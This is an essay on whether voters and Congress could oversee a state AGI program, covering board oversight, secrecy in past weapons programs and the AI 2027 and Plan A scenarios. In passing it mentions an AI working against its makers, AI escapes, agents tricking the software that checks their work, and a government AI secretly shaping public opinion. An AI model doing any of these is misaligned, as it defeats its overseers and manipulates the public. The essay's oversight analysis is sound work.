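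The report models its proposed oversight on the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and the project would need a way to halt after a serious security breach or if a system looked too hard to control. Overseers would talk to researchers directly, because some AI companies had reportedly used their policy staff to filter what officials heard. The report does not specify how many people would have to approve a decision or which decisions would count as major.

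The report's funding plan works against its oversight plan. Harris and Harris expected the project to cost well over $300 billion a year. They wanted private investors to pay for much of it in return for a share of the profits, and the government to pay for security, safety research and oversight. They recommended "no-year" money, which does not expire at the end of the budget year, so that a dispute in Congress could not freeze the project. They acknowledged that this would reduce Congress's power over the budget. Investors waiting for profits would also have a reason to oppose delays.

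Congress could limit this problem by funding safety research and oversight with money that does not expire, and requiring a new vote to fund each larger training run. A budget dispute would then delay the more dangerous work while safety research and oversight continued.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a civilian board of technical experts that Congress would create, with the legal power to approve or reject each major step. The project would need the board's approval before training a system, after the main stage of training, before using the system internally, and before giving it access to more computers or data. Each time, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. The work would stop unless a supermajority of the board accepted it.

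This reverses the usual advantage of an existing program, because disagreement leads to a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely, since researchers cannot yet write a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than today's.

One of the report's models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. No more than three can belong to one party. If an AGI board had the same membership and needed a two-thirds vote to approve a step, a full board would need four votes. At least one would have to come from outside the largest party, and any two members could block approval. But if the president left one seat empty, two-thirds of the remaining four would be three votes, so three members of one party could approve the step alone. A law that always required four votes would prevent that.

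The board would not require legislators to inspect the project themselves, which might be an advantage because inspections would win them few votes. Auditors would do more of the routine work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with expertise in AI. The law already requires the Pentagon's inspector general to report to Congress twice a year, and the public can see the reports within 60 days, except for material that could endanger national security. But an AGI program's most important test results might fall under that exception.

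Experience with weapons programs suggests that an automatic stop can delay a program without ending it. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, a weapon whose unit cost has grown 25 percent beyond the current estimate, or 50 percent beyond the original one, faces cancellation unless the defense secretary certifies that it is essential and meets other conditions. By 2024, the estimated cost of the Air Force's new land-based nuclear missile had risen 81 percent. The Pentagon certified the missile but had to restructure the program, which added years to its schedule. An AGI board would be stricter because the people running the program could not exempt themselves from a stop.

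A president might still try to control the board. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of the models for the proposal. A president could also appoint experts known to favor speed, and the Senate might confirm them if it was worried about China.

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could only give advice. With the powers that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, their eight votes would have stopped the crash program, at least for a while. But Congress could have taken those powers away, and the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled legislation on the subject, wanted the bomb.

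## What does secrecy do to accountability?

Secrecy weakens the public's power to slow a program, because voters can't punish what they don't know about. It also removes one of a leader's reasons to hurry, because a hidden success wins no votes. If leaders kept everything secret, elections might have little effect on the pace of an AGI program. But leaders have a lot of control over what stays secret. If they announced successes and hid failures, they would still have a reason to hurry and much less reason to be careful.

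### What classification takes away

The law keeps the existence, cost or content of a classified program from the public and from most legislators. To hold a leader accountable for a program, voters have to know it exists, judge how well it is going, and work out who is responsible. Classification can interfere with all three.

People can't oppose a program they don't know about. They might still tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but they would be thinking of commercial products. In Wlezien's thermostat model, they would be reacting to the pace they could see, which might be much slower than the real one.

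A secret program is hard to judge even for the people allowed to know about it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret warrantless surveillance program. He was not allowed to discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" it, and kept a sealed copy of the letter. An AGI program's test results would be at least as technical as the details of that surveillance program.

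Legislators can also fail to judge programs that are public. Garamendi (2026), a Democratic congressman who has long criticized nuclear spending, argues in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* that Congress has become too deferential to military leaders on nuclear weapons. He complains that Congress held no hearings on the Air Force's late and over-budget land-based missile. A commission that Congress created to review nuclear strategy did not estimate the cost of its recommendations. Publishing an AGI program's budget would therefore not guarantee that anyone examined it closely.

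Secrecy makes it hard for voters to connect a result with the leader whose decision led to it. Many secret American records stay closed for 25 years, and some for longer. By then the president who made the decision has usually left politics.

### How secret programs get their money

Congress funds classified programs, but few members see the details. The government publishes a total for intelligence spending each year without saying what the money buys. Other secret work appears in the budget under a vague heading or in a classified annex that members have to read in a secure room.

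The Pentagon runs its most sensitive projects as "special access programs", which limit information to people on an approved list. The law requires it to report on these programs every year to the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees, and to notify those committees 30 days before starting a new one. For a few programs, the defense secretary can waive the normal reports and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, a total of eight of the 535 members of Congress.

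A different group of eight hears about the most sensitive covert actions, which are secret operations to influence events abroad. It consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the heads of the two intelligence committees. A domestic AGI project would more likely come under the Pentagon's rules, or similar ones at the Energy Department.

These rules are stricter than any during the Second World War. But eight informed legislators cannot explain a secret program to their constituents or openly ask colleagues to vote against it.

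### The Manhattan Project and Congress

The Roosevelt administration first paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had already given the War Department. Most of it came from two accounts, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". By 1944 the project needed new money, so officials had to tell someone in Congress.

Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organizer of wartime science, explained the Manhattan Project to seven members of Congress. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) lists them as three House leaders and four senators, two of whom were the senior members of the subcommittee that handled military spending. The House leaders approved the project without reservation and agreed to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that certain items "should not be questioned", in the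 words of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project.

In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024), the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson said that Congress approved $800 million for the Manhattan Project in one year under "expediting production". She read the floor debates and found no real discussion of it. One senator was invited to the secret briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going.

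According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), the historian Barton Bernstein complained that Edmondson's original article contained errors and mostly repeated what historians already knew. But the basic story does not depend on her, because Groves also wrote that the War Department had hidden its requests inside others.

Senator Harry Truman came closest to exposing the project. He led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in 1943 he asked Stimson about a huge plant being built near Pasco, Washington, to make plutonium. Stimson told him it was secret, and Truman dropped the matter. His committee once decided to visit the plant anyway, but the War Department refused to let it in. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but did not learn what the plant was for until Roosevelt died in April.

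By then other members were losing patience. In February, Under Secretary of War Patterson warned Stimson of "growing restlessness" in Congress (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). About 120,000 people worked on the project, and members had heard from constituents about expensive housing and waste. Members knew something enormous was under way but could not find out what. Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, then declined to answer several other questions.

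Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican known for surprise visits to military sites, would not accept this. He told Patterson he had a duty to find out what the money was for, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested letting four carefully chosen members of Congress tour the main sites. Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Statecraft relays Groves's claim that they were impressed enough to ask whether it needed more money, though Edmondson advised some skepticism about Groves's stories.

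Pry, who calls it a myth that Congress played no role in the Manhattan Project, is right that the project depended on a few congressional leaders. But those leaders mainly found the money and stopped other members from asking about it. The members who did ask mostly wanted to know about waste. They could not ask whether the country should build the bomb, because they did not know the project was building one.

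Roosevelt won re-election in November 1944 without being able to take credit for the Manhattan Project. Its managers pushed it about as fast as they could because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and they sometimes put speed ahead of secrecy. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* recounts how Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered a security clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the bomb laboratory, despite an investigator's suspicion that he still had Communist ties. Groves later explained that in all such decisions "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

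Officials worried about what would happen when the secret came out. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war economy, warned Roosevelt that if the Manhattan Project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". He proposed an outside review by scientists. But the same fear could make managers hurry, since a working bomb would be the best justification for the money spent.

### Two British weapons

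Britain continued to keep its atomic weapons work secret in peacetime. In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. Attlee did not tell the rest of the Cabinet, and he left out two senior ministers who had objected to the cost of an earlier stage. Parliament learned of the work 16 months later, when the defense minister briefly replied to a question that Britain was developing atomic weapons. He gave no cost or timetable, and few people took much notice.

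Attlee got no electoral benefit from the bomb. He lost the election of October 1951, and the program continued under Winston Churchill, who was surprised to find that Attlee had spent nearly £100 million on it without Parliament realizing. Britain tested the bomb a year after the election, and Churchill announced the success to the House of Commons.

The second case involved a failure to control costs. In the early 1970s a Conservative government began upgrading the warheads on Britain's Polaris submarine missiles so that they could get past the missile defenses around Moscow. The project, called Chevaline, continued under two Labour prime ministers, Harold Wilson and James Callaghan. Labour had promised in its October 1974 manifesto not to move toward a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Whether Chevaline broke that promise was debatable, but voters could not consider the question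 because they did not know the project existed.

Francis Pym, the defense secretary in Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, revealed Chevaline to Parliament in January 1980. Britain had held three general elections since work began, and the cost had risen from an early estimate of £175 million to about £1 billion, partly because of inflation. The missiles entered service in 1982, years late, and a parliamentary spending committee complained that it should have been told about the project much sooner.

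Chevaline shows that a program doesn't necessarily go faster when the public can't interfere. Its managers never had to explain a missed deadline in public. The Manhattan Project was just as hidden from voters and moved much faster, but it had almost unlimited resources and a war to win. A secret AGI program might resemble either one, depending on how urgently its leaders wanted AGI.

### Why secrecy cuts both ways

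If voters knew nothing about a state AGI program, they would not vote against it, and a leader would gain nothing from finishing a system before an election. The leader could still want to hurry for reasons unrelated to the election, such as competition with China, a place in history, or a belief that AGI would do enormous good.

A president could still have some electoral motive to pursue AGI under complete secrecy, because voters can reward a result without knowing what produced it. The president might use a secret AGI system to stop a cyberattack or find a way to lower energy costs, then take credit for the result. The system would have to be ready before the election to help the campaign.

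The effect of secrecy therefore depends on which facts the public has:

| What voters can see | Pressure to slow down | Electoral reason to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Little, apart from leaders' fear of a later scandal | Little, unless the system produces benefits people notice |
| The program, but no results | Some, over its cost, data centers and possible dangers | Some, if leaders expect to announce a success |
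| The program and its successes | Weak, because failures stay hidden | Strong, if voters like what they see |
| The program, its successes and its failures | Strong after a serious failure | Weaker, because a rushed launch could go wrong in public |

The third row is the most worrying because leaders would have the same reasons to rush a launch as in a public program, but not the main electoral reason to test the system first.

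### Announcing the successes

American presidents have revealed secret weapons at politically useful times. In July 1964, Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater for president. He had accused Lyndon Johnson's administration of neglecting new weapons. The following week, Johnson announced a new spy plane, the SR-71. It did not fly until December, after Johnson had won the election, so he got the publicity before anyone knew whether the plane would work.

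Jimmy Carter's administration did something similar in August 1980, about ten weeks before he lost to Ronald Reagan. Reagan had been attacking Carter for canceling the B-1 bomber. Defense Secretary Harold Brown then confirmed that the United States was developing aircraft that radar could hardly detect. Brown said that press leaks had left him little choice, but Republicans accused him of revealing a military secret to help Carter's campaign.

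These cases show that leaders can time a disclosure to help them in an election, but not that Johnson or Carter made engineers work faster to have something to disclose. Eisenhower passed up the chance when he refused to publish the spy photographs that would have undermined Kennedy's claims about a missile gap. But an AGI program would offer more opportunities for well-timed disclosures, because a president could demonstrate what a system does without explaining how it works.

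Voters might learn to be suspicious of a leader who announces only good news. Suppose everyone knows that the government is testing a system this year and will publish the result only if the system passes. If the year ends without an announcement, voters can conclude that the system failed. Economists call this unraveling, because hiding bad news stops working once people know what silence means.

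It breaks down if voters don't know whether there was a test. Say they think there is a 50 percent chance that the government ran one, and that half of all systems pass. There are then two ways for the government to stay silent. With a probability of 0.5 it ran no test, and with a probability of 0.25 it ran one and the system failed. The chance that silence means failure is

0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1/3

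If the government published its testing schedule in advance, the public would be certain to know when tests were planned. That would make a failure much harder to hide, even if the details of the tests stayed secret.

Hiding failures can also change the decision to launch. In the hypothetical launch decision before an election, the president expected to gain from launching if the chance of visible failure was below about 13 percent. If the government could hide three-quarters of failures without political harm, the president would expect to gain as long as the total chance of failure was below about 38 percent.

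### Could an AGI program stay hidden?

A large new AGI program would be hard to hide completely. Its data centers might use as much electricity as a city, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of a construction site. Power companies would have to plan for the demand, and a chipmaker would have to explain late orders to its other customers. If a few hundred leading researchers suddenly stopped publishing and left their jobs, their colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

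A government could hide a program better by using existing data centers. From outside, a data center looks much the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a secret system. If the government worked through private companies, their commercial business would provide cover.

People would be a greater risk to an AGI program's secrecy than buildings. The Manhattan Project's declassified official history describes more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood 2014). Most of the leaks that security officers traced came from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. An AGI program might employ far fewer people with important secrets, and it could watch them more closely. But some of them might believe that the project could kill everyone, which is a stronger reason to talk than most wartime workers had.

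A leak may still come too late for voters to act on it. The New York Times knew about the surveillance program that troubled Rockefeller before the 2004 presidential election. The government argued that publishing would harm national security, and the paper held the story until December 2005, after George W. Bush, who had authorized the program, had won his second term. During World War II, House Speaker Sam Rayburn also stopped a story about the atomic bomb by telling a reporter that a good American would not write it.

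The government could hide its AI systems' capabilities more easily than the program itself. Outsiders can learn a lot about a commercial AI model by using it, but they could not use one that never left a government network. The public might know where the program's data centers were and what they cost, but not whether the latest system could do a scientist's job or had tried to escape. Opponents could then campaign against the program's electricity use but not against its most dangerous decisions, because they would not know about them.

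### The argument over secret AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for locking down AGI development. *The Project*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He fears China would otherwise steal the "weights", the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to a copy of the system. He thinks preventing this will require secure buildings, intensive background checks, constant monitoring of researchers and limits on their freedom to leave.

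Aschenbrenner also argues that security makes time for safety. Suppose test results are ambiguous and the project's leaders want to delay the next training run by three months. If the weights are safe, America can use some of its lead to do more tests, but if China has already stolen them, it can keep going while America waits. On this argument, secrecy lets leaders slow down if they want to, but it doesn't require them to.

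He wants to keep only part of the project secret. He expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for it, says the government probably shouldn't keep Congress uninformed the way it did in the 1940s, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. The public would know about the project and who ran it, but probably not much about its results.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, took the opposite side in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He argued that secrecy would leave the hardest safety problems to a small group of insiders, when many more experts could be looking for mistakes. Insiders would also have reasons to persuade themselves their system was safe. And whoever controlled a secret AGI could gain enormous power before anyone else could object.

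Kokotajlo pointed out that the Manhattan Project was secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies got inside the project, so most legislators knew less about the bomb than the Soviet government did. American officials did not realize how badly their security had failed. Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) quotes an official history from 1944 claiming that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss of information.

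But the Manhattan Project did hide the bomb from America's enemies, Germany and Japan. Aschenbrenner could also draw the opposite lesson from the Soviet spies, that an AGI project needs much tighter security. The two men disagree most about whether theft is a greater danger than having too few people check the work.

Some of that conflict would disappear if the government protected the weights and technical methods but published what its systems could do and how they had failed. A rival can't copy a model from a statement that it failed a safety test. Publishing this information would still be risky, because learning that something is possible can encourage a rival to try it, and even a carefully edited account can reveal too much. According to Pry, the US government's official report on the atomic bomb, published in August 1945, helped Soviet scientists with part of their own program.

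Secrecy can also damage a technology's reputation for decades. Chessen and Martell count only 11 deaths from the nuclear power industry in 70 years, but argue that Americans lost trust in nuclear power partly because of its association with nuclear weapons. A secret AGI program might move quickly at first and then meet much stronger opposition once people learned about it.

Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that citizens had effectively surrendered control of nuclear weapons to a small group of experts and officials. He called this guardianship, meaning rule by people who supposedly know best. Dahl did not think that technical knowledge gave them the right to decide, because choices about nuclear weapons also involve moral judgments, such as how much risk to accept and whose lives to endanger. Similarly, an AI expert might be better than a voter at estimating the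 chance of losing control of a system, but has no special authority to say what chance is acceptable.

Michael Colaresi was more optimistic in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). He accepted that democracies need some secrets, but argued that leaders can still be held accountable if the public eventually finds out what they did. Legislators with real investigative powers, freedom of information laws and a free press make later exposure likely. Leaders who expect exposure have a reason to behave well while the secret lasts, and citizens have more reason to trust them. Byrnes's warning to Roosevelt shows how the prospect of exposure can worry officials years in advance.

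Delayed disclosure would work less well for AGI if the harm were irreversible or the leaders responsible had already left office, so the delay would have to be short. Congress could require an independent inspector to publish a summary of every major test within, say, 90 days, including the failures, while keeping the technical details secret. Because the dates would be fixed, a president could not release good results just before an election and hold bad ones until after it. But a fast enough program could build and deploy a more powerful system before the 90 days were up.

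## In a fast AGI scenario, would voters get a say in time?

In the fastest published scenarios, the most important decisions about AGI come between elections, and voters influence those decisions only by worrying the few people who make them. If AI progresses more slowly, Americans will vote several times before anyone builds AGI. The scenarios are guesses by people who expect fast progress, so they aren't evidence of what voters would do. But some describe a government's steps toward control of AGI month by month, so readers can compare those steps with the electoral calendar and with what happened in 2026.

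### The public in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a private American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research and then builds superintelligence. By late 2027, government officials help run the company, which makes it close to a state AGI program.

In the AI 2027 scenario, only about 200 employees of the fictional company OpenBrain, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know in January 2027 how capable its best system is. In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version to the public. 25 percent of Americans approve of the company and 60 percent disapprove, a net approval of −35 points that is falling toward −40 by August.

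The White House knows that AI is unpopular but believes it will lose catastrophically to China if the country stops. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and concentrates on the race. Congress has little influence. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop the company.

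In the scenario, someone leaks a memo to The New York Times in October 2027 suggesting that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, many opposition legislators make stopping AI their top priority, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has two endings from that point.

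In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The next month, China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favor negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. People's last chance to keep control of their future probably comes in December 2027, 11 months before the presidential election, which this ending never mentions.

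In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its own fears. Researchers shut down Agent-4 and build a safer system whose reasoning they can read. By the March 2028 primaries, AI is the top issue for voters, and most want it to stop. The vice president campaigns for president on having prevented a dangerous superintelligence.

But the project keeps building more capable systems because China is close behind, and it reaches superintelligence in April 2028, seven months before the election. In May the government releases a smaller version with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. A treaty with China helps the vice president go from trailing badly to leading by five points, and he wins easily.

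In the slowdown ending, superintelligence already exists by the time of the election, so voters can't decide whether to build it. They can still choose who oversees it, because the vice president's opponent wants Congress to control it. But it is unclear how freely they choose, since their government has used a superhuman system to change their minds about AI.

The same public outcry comes before both endings, so it does not determine the outcome by itself. The votes in the two endings differ by two people on a committee of ten, and public pressure could plausibly sway that many, but the scenario gives no estimate of how likely that is. The race ending was written first, and the other was added to show a more hopeful outcome as well.

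### How 2026 compares

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario had correctly predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026. Its political assumptions have a more mixed record.

Most Americans want AI to slow down, and the White House has so far responded much as the scenario expected, with reassurance and a promise to stay ahead of China. McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations article, *The Coming AI Backlash*, noted that leading American companies were holding back their most advanced models for fear of misuse. Voters may therefore be judging AI by weaker systems than the ones that matter most.

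Other assumptions look less accurate:

- *Salience.* Less than 1 percent of voters called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote in October 2026. The scenario has 20 percent calling AI the country's biggest problem a year later.
- *Reaction to bad news.* The leak in the scenario causes a massive backlash, but the real escapes of summer 2026 barely moved opinion. The fictional story also reveals that AI could do most white-collar jobs, which might upset people more than a cyberattack.
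- *Company leaders.* OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes continuing at almost full speed. In autumn 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.
- *Congress.* The opposition party will control both chambers from January 2027, so it can issue subpoenas nine months before Congress does so in the scenario.

Two of these differences, the companies' calls for a slowdown and the change in Congress, make restraint more likely than *AI 2027* suggests. The other two make it less likely, because a president has less to fear from voters who care little about AI and don't react to accidents.

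### What the Project and Plan A need from voters

If a government AGI project began by 2027 or 2028, as Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, the Democratic Congress that voters elected in November 2026 would have to approve much of its funding. Because the president is a Republican, the project would need support from both parties, and probably a widespread belief that the country faced an emergency.

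The president in *AI 2027* needs much less support. He creates the Oversight Committee by expanding an existing defense contract. In the slowdown ending, he uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. He can do this because the companies' leaders agree not to sue in return for a place in the project. With the consent of a few executives, a president might be able to act without public support.

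Centralizing the work could affect its pace in ways besides pooling computing power and adding bureaucracy. Forethought argues that a faster American program could slow down later, because a bigger lead over China would give it more time to pause. Ending the competition between American companies would also remove one of their reasons to hurry, though teams inside a single project might still race each other.

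In *AI 2027*, the president centralizes computing power because the slowdown has erased America's lead, and once the lead returns, he tries to defeat China outright rather than pause for longer. A single project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, as Forethought points out, so voters might learn less about what AI could do.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's team published in July 2026, recommends, but does not predict, a much slower path called Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree to slow down together and inspect each other's data centers, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a team member, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

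The plan does not explain how voters would come to elect a president willing to propose this. Alexander, who wrote some of it, admits that the plan's America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat". Later in the plan, political will comes partly from AI forecasting tools that voters and politicians have learned to trust. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent, according to a summary of his interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

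If a president signed the deal in 2029, it would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew in 2018. Voters could also end an AI agreement by electing someone who opposes it, perhaps without thinking much about AI.

People who voted for slower AI might also be surprised by the result. Under Plan A, the economy would grow by about 85 percent in a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37. The government would pay everyone a dividend from the proceeds. Most people who wanted a slowdown to protect their jobs would lose them anyway, so support for Plan A could depend more on the dividend than on safety.

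Kokotajlo now favors a first step that needs less agreement. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. One rule his team lists would make companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and leave 20 percent for research. Voters might accept that more readily than a pause, because they would keep the products they use. A government AGI program with no customers would need a different limit.

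Anger at AI companies could lead voters to demand a state AGI program. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if AI dominated a campaign, the candidate with the simplest solution would win, and that taking over the companies is simpler than a treaty with China. A promise to take them over might be popular with people who distrust Silicon Valley, but it wouldn't specify how fast the government would develop AGI. Voters who hoped the government would be more careful might instead give it the means to race.

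### How far AI moves between elections

Some recent measurements suggest that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. If the doubling time is d months, the growth over t months is

growth = 2^(t/d)

Federal elections are 24 months apart. With a four-month doubling time, that is six doublings, or 64-fold growth. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth between federal elections | An 8-hour task becomes | Growth in a four-year presidential term |
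|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64-fold | about 3 months of full-time work | 4,096-fold |
| 7 months | 11-fold | about 2 weeks | 116-fold |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 4 days | 16-fold |
| 2 years | 2-fold | 2 days | 4-fold |

McGuire used the four-month figure to predict that the best models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election, which is about eight doublings. If the measure is task length, this claim is too strong, because a system that can work on a problem for 250 times as long is not necessarily 250 times better at everything. Tidy test tasks also leave out much of what makes real work hard.

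At the fastest rate in the table, with AI doubling every four months, ordinary politics looks very slow. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to write its recommendations, which is about one doubling. The campaign against the supersonic airliner took four years to win, or 12 doublings. If AI doubled every two years instead, a campaign of that length would span two doublings.

### Which elections would come first?

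Kokotajlo thinks AI is about as likely to fully automate AI research before the end of 2028 as after. That date falls between the presidential election on November 7, 2028, and the inauguration on January 20, 2029. Voters will have chosen a new president by then, but the old one will still be making the decisions.

On this forecast, the election is slightly more likely than not to come first. That would help voters only if the candidates had said what they would do. Even then, there would be little time to change course, because Kokotajlo expects automated research to speed up progress dramatically.

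How much time voters would have is very uncertain. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. If this transition began on January 1, 2029, the fast version would take about ten weeks and end less than two months into the new president's term. The slow version would last until the end of 2033, after the elections of 2030 and 2032.

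There are also reasons to expect AGI much later, or not at all. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which a shortage of training data limits progress, AI agents learn to trick the software that checks their work, and American investment stalls. AI becomes useful for many narrow jobs but never reaches general intelligence. In the scenario, models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with McGuire's account of AI tools that find software flaws better than the best human professionals, though a plateau could begin later.

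Even *AI 2027* contains an argument for slower progress. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer in March 2027, each working 30 times faster than a person, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. This is because experiments also need computing power and good judgment about what to try. If those limits are tighter than *AI 2027* estimates, automating research might speed it up far less than the scenario predicts.

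Kokotajlo replies that people have repeatedly predicted that AI was about to stop progressing, and that AI has got past each supposed barrier within a couple of years. This is a good reason to doubt the next such prediction, but it doesn't prove that no barrier exists.

Counting from December 2026, the number of elections before AGI would be:

| When AGI arrives | Federal elections before it | Presidential elections among them |
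|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 1 | 1 |
| End of 2030 | 2 | 1 |
| End of 2035 | 4 | 2 |
| End of 2045 | 9 | 5 |

With four or nine elections, voters could respond to harm they had seen, such as lost jobs. The parties would have time to develop different positions, and Congress would vote on a program's budget every year. Campaigns as slow as those against nuclear testing and the supersonic airliner could succeed before the most dangerous systems existed.

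A longer wait would not necessarily favor caution, though. Leaders would have more elections to rush the program for, and any law that slowed AI would have to survive several changes of government. People might also get used to AI and stop asking for limits. More elections would give voters more influence over the program, whether they wanted to slow it or speed it up.

### What can act faster than an election

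Fear of the next election affects a leader immediately, but less so when the election is far away. If AI research were automated in early 2029, a new president would have almost two years before the midterms and almost four before facing voters again. The fastest progress could then come when electoral pressure was weakest.

Congress can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 it passed a $2.2 trillion COVID-19 relief law two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. In 2008, five weeks before a presidential election, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Stock prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days after the first vote.

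In both cases the president wanted the law, and it mainly provided money. A law to stop a president's own AGI program would probably face a veto, so Congress might find it easier to fund a crash program in an emergency than to halt one. In the slowdown ending, Congress does no more than send payments to displaced workers. McGuire also warned that rules written in reaction to a crisis could be hasty, and might damage American competitiveness without protecting people.

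A leak can affect an AGI program faster than a law can. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes in the same month that the leaked memo appears. But managers can make leaks less likely. When OpenBrain's staff need security clearances in May 2027, the company sidelines or fires people who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they will leak information.

Resignations can also force a leader to back down. In October 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire the prosecutor who was investigating Watergate. Three days later, after a public outcry, Nixon agreed to give a court the White House tapes he had been withholding. AGI researchers would have more power still, because a project might be unable to continue without them. In the AI 2027 scenario, protests by OpenBrain's employees stop the White House from replacing the company's chief executive.

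That power would shrink as AI took over the research. By May 2027, losing staff does OpenBrain only modest harm. Researchers who wanted to slow a project by leaving would therefore have to go early, before the danger was obvious to everyone else. A later resignation could still alert the public, but the project would continue.

### Will AI dominate the 2028 campaign?

McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He acknowledges that this probably seems absurd to most Americans, since AI played no part in the 2024 race and was not on Gallup's list of the most important issues when he wrote. He expects that to change as people lose their jobs to AI and the disruption becomes personal. Plan A imagines a similar 2028 race, in which AI is the biggest topic, according to the company blog SmarterX.

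AI became a higher priority for voters during 2026 but remained far behind the cost of living, so probably only large job losses or a serious accident would make it their top issue by 2028. Polls might understate its effect, because a voter who lost a job to AI could name jobs as the main issue.

Quartz reported that likely candidates from both parties have begun to take positions on AI. In May 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to plan for white-collar job losses and study ways to give people a share of the economy's capital. Like the job programs in *AI 2027*, these policies could reduce the harm from AI without slowing its development.

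Support for pausing AI is harder to find. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that potential Democratic candidates were avoiding the idea, while midterm candidates from both parties had been quicker to embrace a pause on data centers. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought the Democrats were making a strategic mistake and asked what would happen if Vice President JD Vance became the first major candidate, apart from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to support a data center moratorium. Rodriguez and Cox report that Vance has read *AI 2027*, though that does not mean he agrees with it.

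Even if McGuire is right about the campaign, voters might not get to choose the pace. He considers both the current lack of regulation and a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable, and wants safety rules along with the largest possible lead over China. In *AI 2027*, every candidate promises some mixture of winning the race and staying safe. If the real candidates did the same, AI could dominate the debates and the winner would still have no clear instruction from voters.

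The candidates in Plan A offer voters more of a choice. The options include a verified slowdown with other countries and an American-led coalition to fight China. An election between those two would give voters a say over how fast AGI arrived, provided the winner took office before the decision was made.
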